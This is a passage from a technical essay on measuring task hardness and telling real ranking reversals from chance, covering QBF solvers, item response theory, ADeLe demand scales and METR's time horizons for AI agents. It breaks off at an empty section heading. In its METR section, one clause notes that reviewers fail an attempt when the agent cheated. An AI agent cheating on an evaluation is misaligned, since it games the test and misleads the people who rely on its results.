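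Time also mixes a task's length with its difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right. It takes much longer than one addition, but none of the additions is harder. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass the exercise only about 60% of the time. A model that knows more but makes more slips could therefore rank above another model on a short, hard task and below it on a long, easy one, even if both tasks take a person equally long.

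Having an expert label each question as easy, medium or hard takes less work than timing people. The expert often counts the reasoning steps a question seems to need. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) used this method for 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The 160 easy questions needed one step, such as finding a deadline in a passage. The 182 medium ones needed a calculation or several clauses read together, and the 64 hard ones needed several regulations or complex arithmetic.

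Pall tested twelve language models, and accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard questions for only three of them. Labels unrelated to difficulty would produce that order by chance about one time in six, or for two of the twelve models, so these labels did little better than random ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 79.4% on easy questions and 90.6% on hard ones, and five other models also did better on the hard questions, by smaller margins.

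Pall suggests that the hard questions usually spell out the chain of amendments a reader has to follow, while many medium ones depend on a single qualifying phrase that is easy to miss, so a question with more steps can also give more explicit guidance. The scoring may also have contributed, because a program marked most answers by comparing their text or numbers with a reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest fall, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones. Its overall score rose from 76.1% to 94.8% when another language model judged the answers for content instead, so some of its hard answers that were marked wrong may have been correct but in a format the program didn't accept.

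The type of task was a better guide to difficulty than the label. The models averaged 67.2% on numerical questions and 77.8% on questions about the order and timing of events. Of the four types, those that were hard for one model were largely hard for the others. The easiest type, spotting contradictions between two passages, averaged 91.5%, but the right answer was "no" for 53 of its 62 questions.

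### Difficulty inferred from many models

Item response theory avoids human judgement by estimating difficulty from results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each question i has a difficulty βᵢ and each AI model j has an ability θⱼ. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)).

The probability of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers.

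Kordi, Nayak and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for testing models, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each benchmark. Many models on the site are variants of a few common ones, so the number of independent models is much smaller. They sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten groups of equal size, then checked the result on Qwen3 models, which were not used in the difficulty estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

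The estimated difficulties agreed poorly with human measures. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order.

| Benchmark | Human measure | Correlation with estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
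| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The first two rows are the highest correlations that Kordi and colleagues found. On ARC, a set of school science questions, school grade and experts' ratings of difficulty also correlated only weakly with the estimates. They conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what is hard for people. The data better support a weaker version of this claim, because answer length is only a rough stand-in for human difficulty, and a rating with three levels cannot closely match a fine ordering. The questions in a benchmark such as GSM8K are also all of similar difficulty for an adult, which lowers any correlation. Still, the number of reasoning steps is not a reliable way to sort questions by difficulty for models,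 since it worked fairly well on one mathematics benchmark and failed on another.

Estimated difficulty is unavailable until many models have answered the question, and it can change when the set of models changes. The Rasch model also assumes that there are no reversals. It gives an AI model with higher ability a better chance on every question, so the fitting procedure treats any reversal in the data as noise. Someone who sorts questions by these estimates may still find reversals in the real results, but the order depends mostly on how the majority of models performed, and a model with unusual strengths hardly affects it.

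### Annotated demand scales

Zhou and Pacchiardi, with José Hernández-Orallo and others, designed a measure that does not depend on a population of models. Their collection, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, using written descriptions and three example questions for each level. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person.

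The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) define a question's level as a number l such that a random group of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (They ask for the highest such number, but must mean the lowest, since a larger group only makes a correct answer more likely.) By this definition, about 0.3% to 3% of people could answer a level 3 question. They used the definition as a rule of thumb for writing the descriptions, and no one tested the questions on groups of people.

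To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

The researchers then plotted a success curve for each of 15 language models on each scale, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on natural science and an average accuracy of 62% on those questions. As Zhou and colleagues point out, adding many more copies of the hardest questions would push that average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

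The fitted curves all fall as demand rises, which is only weak evidence that the models do worse, because the researchers gave half the weight in each fit to an artificial point with zero success at level 20. Predictions on new questions are better evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict each model's successes from the ratings alone. They scored it by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. On the new tasks and new benchmarks, it beat a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text.

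Larger models mostly had higher abilities on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were clearly better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information and at understanding other people's beliefs. A large model without such reasoning could therefore beat a smaller reasoning model on questions that demand knowledge but lose to it on questions that demand logic.

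Ratings by a language model are not fully independent of the models being tested. GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This may be a coincidence, or GPT-4o may tend to give high ratings to whatever it finds hard. A second set of ratings, by DeepSeek-V3, predicted success about as well, which gives some support to coincidence. ADeLe also has few good questions at level 5 or above, so it needs harder ones to distinguish the strongest models of late 2026.

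### Which measures resemble quantifier blocks

The table gives the answers to the four questions, with quantifier blocks in the first row for comparison.

| Measure | Available before anyone tries? | Independent of the contestants? | Does every contestant do worse as it rises? | Separates contestants that work differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier blocks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clause-to-variable ratio | Yes | Yes | No, difficulty peaks in the middle | For some counting algorithms |
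| Treewidth | Yes | Yes | Only algorithms that rely on it | In theory |
| Predicted running time | Yes, after training | No | Only the solver it was fitted to | Yes |
| Human effort | Only after people have tried | Yes | Not if length and depth affect models differently | Possibly |
| Expert labels | Yes | Yes | Often not | Little evidence |
| Difficulty from many models | No | No | Mostly | Poorly, on a single scale |
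| Demand scales | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |

Treewidth is the measure most like the number of quantifier blocks, because both are exact properties of a formula that matter more to some methods than to others. Among the measures for AI questions, demand scales are the most similar, because an annotator can rate a new question before any model sees it and different scales favour different kinds of model. However, a demand rating depends on the wording of the scale and on who applies it, whereas a count of quantifier blocks is the same whoever does it.

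Some AI tasks do have true structural parameters. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 115 tasks in which a model has to recognise or produce strings that follow a formal rule, such as "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's". The Chomsky hierarchy sorts such rules by the kind of memory a machine needs to apply them, from a fixed amount at the lowest level to an unlimited amount at the highest. The level of the rule and the length of the string are known in advance and don't depend on the models. Dong and colleagues found that performance fell as the level rose, so the level tracks difficulty for language models more closely than the number of blocks does for QBF solvers.

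No comparable parameter is known for open-ended tasks, such as fixing a fault in a large program or writing a report. The words in the instructions or the files in the program are easy to count, but length was an unreliable guide to difficulty even on the short questions that Kordi and colleagues studied. A QBF contains everything that determines whether it is true, but the difficulty of an open-ended task also depends on what the model already knows and on what counts as a good enough result, neither of which can be computed from the text of the task.

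## When a ranking can reverse, and how to tell it from chance

Even with a good hardness measure, "the ranking flipped" can mean three things. The overall order of two solvers can change because a new benchmark has a different mix of easy and hard instances. The order can differ between the easy group and the hard group, which is a ranking reversal. Two equally good solvers can also swap places by chance. Reporting results by group accounts for a change of mix, and choosing a solver for each instance exploits a reversal. Only more data can show whether a swap was due to chance.

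### Changing the mix of easy and hard instances

The 437 original formulas in Lonsing and Egly's study of QBF solvers show how much the mix of formulas matters. The table merges the study's five groups into two, one for formulas with two or three quantifier blocks and one for formulas with four or more.

| Blocks | Formulas | Rev-Qfun | GhostQ | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 278 | 118 (42.4%) | 121 (43.5%) | 52 (18.7%) |
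| 4 or more | 159 | 56 (35.2%) | 24 (15.1%) | 70 (44.0%) |

Let w be the share of formulas with two or three blocks, and suppose that each solver keeps its success rate within each group. Rev-Qfun leads Heretic by 23.7 percentage points in the first group and trails by 8.8 in the second. The two solvers tie overall when

0.237 · w = 0.088 · (1 − w),

which gives w = 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.237), or about 27%. Heretic would lead overall if formulas with two or three blocks made up less than that. They made up 64% of the 437, so Rev-Qfun was well ahead. GhostQ's lead over Heretic was more fragile. The same calculation puts that tie at 54%, so a shift of ten percentage points in the mix would have reversed their order.

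One solver's overall lead over another is a weighted average of its leads in the groups. If solver A leads solver B in every group, no mix of the groups can put B ahead, so changing the mix can reverse the overall order only if the order differs between groups.

A contestant that does better in every hardness group is sure to do better overall only when both contestants face the same instances. Suppose model A gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and model B gets 85% and 35%. If A's developer tests it on 20 easy and 80 hard questions, A scores 50%. If B's developer tests B on 80 easy and 20 hard questions, B scores 75%, although it is worse at both kinds. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

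The 27% figure also depends on the mix of formulas in each group. Heretic's lead over Rev-Qfun came entirely from formulas with 4 to 20 blocks, of which Heretic solved 45 and Rev-Qfun solved 31. Each solved 25 formulas with 21 or more blocks. The tie would have come at 37% if the second group had contained only formulas with 4 to 20 blocks, and Heretic could not have taken the lead if that group had contained only formulas with 21 or more.

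### Where two success curves cross

Hardness measures such as task length have no natural boundary between easy and hard, so it is more useful to compare whole success curves. METR models an AI agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

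Because σ always rises with x, two agents have the same chance of success exactly when the expressions inside σ are equal:

β₁(ln h₁ − ln t) = β₂(ln h₂ − ln t).

Solving for t gives the task length at which the curves cross:

ln t* = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂).

If the slopes are equal and the horizons differ, the curves never cross, and the agent with the longer horizon leads at every task length. If the slopes differ, the curves cross exactly once. The agent with the steeper slope leads on tasks shorter than the crossing point, and the other leads on longer ones.

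Suppose agent A has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, while agent B has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1.2. Their curves cross at 30 minutes.

| Task length | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 87% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 16% |

Agent A has the longer 50% horizon, but agent B has the longer 80% horizon, about 19 minutes compared with 12 for A. The ranking reverses because the curves cross at a success rate between 50% and 80%.

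Two curves can also cross at a task length that has no practical meaning. If B's slope were 0.65 instead of 1.2, the curves would cross at less than one second, and A would lead on every realistic task. Calculating t* involves dividing by the difference between the slopes, so when the slopes are close, a slight error in either one causes a large error in t*. Two fitted curves that cross are therefore weak evidence of a reversal, especially since METR found that one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did.

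### Why a single ability rules out reversals

The two-parameter model of item response theory adds slopes to the Rasch model, but it attaches them to the questions rather than to the AI models. The chance that model j answers question i correctly becomes

P = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θⱼ and bᵢ are again ability and difficulty. The discrimination aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this formula to language models and requires every aᵢ to be positive.

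To compare two models on question i, subtract the expressions inside σ. The difficulty cancels and leaves

aᵢ(θ₁ − θ₂).

Since aᵢ is positive, this has the same sign for every question, so the two-parameter model rules out reversals just as the Rasch model does. The AI model with the higher ability has the higher expected score in every group and under every mix. The three-parameter version adds a fixed chance of guessing correctly, but it still rules out reversals because the chance of success still rises with ability.

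If a benchmark shows a real reversal, this formula must be wrong for it. The models may differ in a second ability that matters more for some questions than for others, or each model may have its own slope, as in METR's curves. A few questions may also have negative discrimination, which means that better models do worse on them. If a whole group of questions did, that would suggest the group measures something else.

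Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. A small Phi-3 model got 3,253 questions right and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters got 3,239, a difference of 14. But exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 questions.

That number alone does not prove a reversal, because two models that each had an independent 56% chance of answering each question correctly would disagree on even more questions, about 2,800. Results on whole tasks are better evidence. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92.0% and the DeepSeek model 56.0%. On 250 questions about geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 21.6% and the DeepSeek model 55.6%. Both gaps are too large to be chance, even allowing for all the pairs of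 models and tasks that Luo and colleagues could have picked. These groups are types of task rather than levels of hardness, but the two-parameter model rules out reversals between groups of any kind.

The second "ability" can be just a tendency to favor one answer. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, a model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the answer was "yes" and none of the 128 where it was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Presumably each model gave the same answer nearly every time. If the hard group in a benchmark contained more "no" questions than the easy group, these two models would show a large reversal that had nothing to do with hardness.

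To allow for such patterns, Luo and colleagues placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map and fitted

P = σ(θₘ + βᵢ − distance between m and i),

where θₘ is the overall strength of model m and βᵢ is how easy question i is. A model does better on questions close to it on the map, so two models can each lead on different questions.

More flexible formulas always fit existing data better, so the researchers also tested predictions on results they had held back. They used 100 models and started from a formula that already gave each model its own strength on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials, raising the typical probability given to the actual result from about 70% to 72%. The gain is modest, but it shows that some differences between models persist even among questions with the same task and correct answer.

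### Treating algorithms as exam questions

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023), in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, kept the standard theory but allowed for reversals by swapping the roles of algorithms and instances. Normally the algorithms are the students and the instances are the exam questions. In their version, each instance is a student and each algorithm is a question, so a "strong student" is an easy instance, one on which algorithms do well.

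The swap matters because the theory gives each question its own slope, and the questions are now algorithms. For results that are simply success or failure, the formula becomes

P = σ(αⱼ(Lⱼ − δᵢ)),

where δᵢ is the difficulty of instance i, and Lⱼ and αⱼ belong to algorithm j. This is METR's curve with L in place of ln h and δ in place of ln t, so two curves can cross in the same way. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles mostly used a related formula for continuous results, such as accuracy or running time. They describe each algorithm by three quantities:

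- The difficulty limit, L, is higher for algorithms that can handle harder instances.
- Consistency is 1/|α|. Oldfield, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *An Item Response Theory-Based R Module for Algorithm Portfolio Analysis*, explain that a highly consistent algorithm performs similarly whatever the difficulty.
- An algorithm is anomalous if α is negative, which means that it does better on hard instances than on easy ones.

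Exam writers usually revise or drop a question that weak students answer better than strong ones. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles treat algorithms as the questions, and they keep the ones that show this reversed pattern, because an algorithm that succeeds where the others fail is valuable in a portfolio. The existing method for fitting the continuous formula could not handle the negative α that this pattern produces, so they modified it.

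A consistent algorithm can still perform poorly. Among 30 classification algorithms tested on 105 datasets, OLM was the most consistent but also had the lowest difficulty limit, because it did badly on almost every dataset. None of the 30 was anomalous overall.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles draw a smooth curve through each algorithm's results to see which algorithm leads at each level of difficulty. In a collection of constraint solvers, which handle a broader class of problems than SAT, one solver led on 72% of the problems, but another, OR-Tools, led among the hardest. In a collection of 1,614 SAT formulas, some solvers did well on easy formulas and declined on harder ones, while others were weak over most of the difficulty range and improved towards the hard end.

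These charts show a leader at every level of difficulty, however small its lead. When the researchers also counted classification algorithms within 0.01 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number that were strong at some level of difficulty rose from 6 to 14. Some of the apparent changes of leader may therefore be noise.

### Groups based on the contestants' own results

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles compute an instance's difficulty from the results of the algorithms they are comparing. This means they don't have to design features, but it can make rankings appear to reverse when they do not.

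In an extreme case, models A and B each have an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, so neither is better on any of them. An evaluator calls a question hard if A got it wrong. On the 50 or so hard questions, A scores 0% and B about 50%. On the easy ones, A scores 100% and B again about 50%. The ranking reverses only because the evaluator sorted the questions by A's chance results.

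Averaging over many algorithms weakens this effect but does not remove it, because chance variation in each algorithm's results still affects the sorting. The method of Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles also gives algorithms with larger |α| more weight in the average.

METR's analysis of why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on METR's public tasks has a milder form of the problem. METR compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 did better on five and tied on the other. It could only have tied or done worse on the 28 tasks left out, because Opus 4.5 had solved those on every attempt. Some of the gaps, such as 100% against 0%, are too large for selection to explain, and METR wanted only to find where the improvement came from. But we can't tell from these six tasks whether Opus 4.6 was better overall.

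Evaluators can avoid the problem by estimating difficulty from other models, as Kordi and colleagues did when they checked their estimates on models they had left out. They can also use one set of attempts to sort the questions by difficulty and new attempts to compare the models.

Using outside models still leaves a subtler bias. If most of them are variants of Llama, the difficulty estimates will mostly describe what is hard for Llama. A new Llama variant will then have a steep success curve, while an unrelated model will have a flatter one because the difficulty order is partly arbitrary for it. The curves may cross only because the hardness measure suits one model better than the other.

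### Could luck explain the group winners?

In Lonsing and Egly's 437 original formulas, a different solver came first in each of the five groups. This sounds like strong evidence of specialisation. But if all 11 solvers were equally good everywhere and luck picked each winner, the chance of five different winners would be

(11 · 10 · 9 · 8 · 7) / 11⁵ ≈ 0.34.

We therefore need to look at the margins as well.

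Most solvers give much the same result when someone runs them again, so the luck lies mainly in which formulas the organisers picked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of a wider population, as NIST does. The standard error, which measures how far a success rate s is likely to stray by luck, is then

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

for n questions. For the gap between two rates, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root.

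At 11–20 blocks, DepQBF solved 20 of 36 formulas (55.6%) and Heretic solved 11 (30.6%), with standard errors of 8.3 and 7.7 points. The gap of 25 points has a standard error of 11.3, so it is 2.2 standard errors wide. If the two solvers were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers often call a result significant when it is below 5%.

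This calculation assumes that luck follows a bell curve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends that assumption only for more than about 100 questions. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a p-value of 0.056, so DepQBF's lead is borderline even on its own.

CAQE's win on formulas with 21 or more blocks is much weaker evidence of a real difference. CAQE solved 30 of 60 formulas and DepQBF solved 28, a gap of 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of 9.1. Equally good solvers would differ by at least that much about 70% of the time.

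The number of comparisons weakens both results further. Eleven solvers make 55 pairs, which gives 275 comparisons across the five groups. If there were no real differences, about 14 of these would still have p-values below 5%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0002 here. DepQBF's lead over Heretic fails this test by a wide margin. Its lead over GhostQ in the same group, 20 formulas to 3, passes with a p-value of about 0.00003. The correction is strict because the comparisons overlap, but making no correction would be worse.

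AI leaderboards have the same weakness. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine language models and corrected for multiple comparisons across all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even though MMLU has thousands of questions. Splitting the questions into groups by hardness would leave far fewer for each comparison.

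### Paired tests

The calculation above treats the two solvers as if they had been run on different formulas. They were run on the same ones, so we can compare them formula by formula. A formula that both solved, or neither did, doesn't help us tell which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the formulas that exactly one of them solved. If the solvers are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss, and the test checks whether one solver won more of them than chance would plausibly produce.

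Lonsing and Egly's tables do not show which formulas each solver solved, but their totals limit how much two solvers' results could overlap. All 11 solvers together solved only 23 of the 36 formulas with 11–20 blocks. Since DepQBF solved 20 of those 23 and Heretic solved 11, both must have solved at least 8 of the same formulas. DepQBF therefore solved between 9 and 12 formulas that Heretic did not, and Heretic solved at most 3 that DepQBF did not. A split of 12 to 3 has a p-value of 0.035, and a split of 9 to 0 has one of 0.004. Pairing strengthens the case for DepQBF, but not enough to pass the corrected threshold. For CAQE and DepQBF at 21 or more blocks, no possible overlap brings the p-value below 0.5.

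Miller recommends paired comparisons for language models too, and calls the gain in precision "free". If two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error).

Pairing helps less when different questions are hard for the two models. For the Phi and DeepSeek models, it would reduce the standard error of the overall gap only from about 0.92 points to 0.81. This limits its use in finding reversals, because reversals are most likely between models that differ in this way.

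Related instances, such as questions about the same passage or formulas from the same game, are not independent evidence. When Miller allowed for shared passages in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. Many QBFs also come in families, so the p-values above are probably too small.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A gap that appears to be two standard errors wide would then be only about one.

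### Testing whether the gap changes with hardness

In a reversal, each model leads in one of the two hardness groups. Evaluators can use an interaction test to check whether the gap between the models changes with hardness. To show a reversal, they must also find that each model's lead in the group where it is ahead is larger than chance would explain.

Rev-Qfun and Heretic show why the two tests can disagree. Rev-Qfun led Heretic by 23.7 points on formulas with two or three blocks and trailed it by 8.8 on formulas with four or more. The gap changed by 32.5 points, with a standard error of 6.6, and chance would produce a change that large only about once in a million times. This is strong evidence of an interaction, meaning that the number of blocks affects the two solvers differently. But Heretic's 8.8-point lead has a standard error of 5.5 and a p-value of about 0.11. A paired test could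 give a p-value anywhere from 0.0001 to about 0.17, depending on how many formulas both solved, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether the ranking reverses.

This also makes the 27% figure very uncertain. If Heretic's true lead in the second group were about 20 points, the top of its 95% range, Heretic would overtake Rev-Qfun once formulas with two or three blocks fell below 45% of the mix. At the bottom of the range, Heretic would be slightly behind in both groups and would never overtake Rev-Qfun.

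GhostQ and Heretic, in contrast, show a clear reversal. Each of their two gaps has a p-value below one in ten million, small enough to remain significant after correcting for every pair and group. But the reversal disappeared when the preprocessor Bloqqer simplified the formulas first. Heretic then led GhostQ in both groups, by 78 to 56 and by 86 to 26.

With a continuous measure such as task length, evaluators can test whether two success curves have different slopes, so they don't have to choose a boundary between groups. They should also check that the curves cross within the range of the tasks and that there are enough tasks on both sides of the crossing. A few careless failures on very easy tasks can flatten a fitted curve, as METR found, and this can create a crossing far from those tasks.

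An evaluator can also shuffle the hardness values among the instances many times, leaving every model's results unchanged. If the gap between two models changes more under the real hardness values than under nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling keeps the models' results paired by instance. Applying the test to the largest change among all pairs of models also corrects for multiple comparisons.

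### Floors and ceilings

Models often tie in the easiest and hardest groups, because nearly all of them succeed on the easiest questions and fail on the hardest. For example, two models might have equal slopes and values inside σ that always differ by 1. On medium questions they might score 50% and 73%. On very easy ones they might score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of less than one question in 200. Although one model is better at every level of hardness, they will usually tie on the very easy questions, and luck can easily put the weaker model ahead.

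The result of the interaction test also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between these two models shrinks from 23 to less than one, so the test would find an interaction. Inside σ, the gap is always 1 and there is no interaction. A true reversal does not depend on the scale, because the model with the higher percentage also has the higher value inside σ.

On 149 of the 437 formulas, including 45 of the 159 with four or more blocks, none of the 11 solvers finished within the time limit. Every pair of solvers ties on those formulas, which makes the gaps between solvers in each group look smaller. A longer time limit might break the ties in either direction, so a tie on the hardest formulas is no evidence that the solvers are equally good at them.

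On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, because models can guess. A group of questions on which every model scores near 25% shows little about how the models rank. Harder questions help separate strong models only if some of those models can answer them.

### How many instances a group needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of size δ:

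n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V / δ².

The first number, z₁, depends on how often we accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often we want to detect a real gap. For the usual choices of 5% and 80%, they are 1.96 and 0.84. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single question. Without pairing, and with success rates near 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a gap of 10 points therefore takes

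n = 2.8² · 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 390

questions per model. The next table applies the same formula to the sizes of some of Lonsing and Egly's groups.

| Formulas in the group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 36 | 33 points |
| 60 | 26 points |
| 159 | 16 points |
| 278 | 12 points |

Detecting a reversal takes more instances than detecting a single gap, because both gaps have to be detected. If the chance of detecting the gap is 80% in each group, the chance of detecting both is 64%. Raising that to 80% takes about 515 instances in each group. Correcting for 275 comparisons raises the requirement for a single gap from 390 instances to about 1,050.

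Pairing reduces these numbers, and a correlation of 0.5 would cut 390 to about 195. With language models, averaging several attempts per question also helps, because it removes some of the noise from answers that vary between attempts. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts help less and less, because they cannot make up for having only 198 questions.

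## Task length as the hardness measure for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a person and fits a separate slope for each agent, so its results could show a ranking reversal. In late 2025, the results seemed to show a reversal between a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The evidence weakened when METR added more tasks, but a wider gap of the same kind appeared between two newer models in 2026.

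### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The task set it adopted in January 2026 contains 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are short software actions, some of which take a person only seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the other five are AI research problems from RE-Bench. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours.

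Paid professionals attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When a task has no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 29% of tasks according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Estimates are much more common among long tasks. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

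Task length here means the time a person needs, not the time an agent spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also avoids jobs that split easily into independent pieces, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This reduces the confusion between length and difficulty that Zhou and colleagues illustrated with ten simple additions.

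Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt pass or fail, and reviewers change a pass to a fail if the agent cheated. METR then finds the horizon h and slope β that make the results most probable under its success curve, P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

The tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate the fit. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds at rate p, set P equal to p and solve for t:

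t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

At 50% the fraction is 1, so t is simply h. At 80% the fraction is one quarter, so t is h divided by 4^(1/β). We can also work backwards from two published horizons to the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of its attempts across two-hour tasks, but its success rate on any one of them may be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must account for most of that variation.

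### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released days later, had a longer 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. But Codex-Max had the longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes compared with 27 for Opus 4.5. METR attributed this to a flatter curve for Opus 4.5, which did relatively well on long tasks.

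METR later tested both models on the enlarged set of tasks. The table gives the original and revised estimates. The slopes and crossing points follow from the published horizons.

| | Original estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Codex-Max, 50% horizon | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 57 min |
| Opus 4.5, 80% horizon | 27 min | 42 min |
| Codex-Max, 80% horizon | 32 min | 41 min |
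| Slopes (Opus 4.5, Codex-Max) | 0.58, 0.85 | 0.68, 0.79 |
| Curves cross at | 46 min | 35 min |
| Success rate at the crossing | 75% | 82% |

In the original estimates, Codex-Max leads on tasks shorter than about 46 minutes and Opus 4.5 leads on longer ones. The curves put Codex-Max at 95% and Opus 4.5 at 91% on five-minute tasks, and at 28% and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

In the revised estimates, Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon at both success rates, though by only one minute at 80%. The curves still cross, but Codex-Max's lead on five-minute tasks has shrunk to one percentage point. By Miller's formula, confirming a lead that small would take about 7,500 five-minute tasks, with one attempt each and no pairing. Because the horizons are rounded to the nearest minute, the curves could cross anywhere from 29 to 42 minutes.

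METR added both models to the new set before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction affected some models more than others, so it could have moved the crossing again.

The published uncertainty is also large. The original 95% interval for Codex-Max's 80% horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes, which includes Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. But the intervals cannot show how uncertain the crossing is, because METR fits each model and computes its interval separately, while much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models were tested on the same ones. For example, when METR dropped seven faulty tasks, the 50% horizons of Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by 28%.

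### A wider gap in 2026

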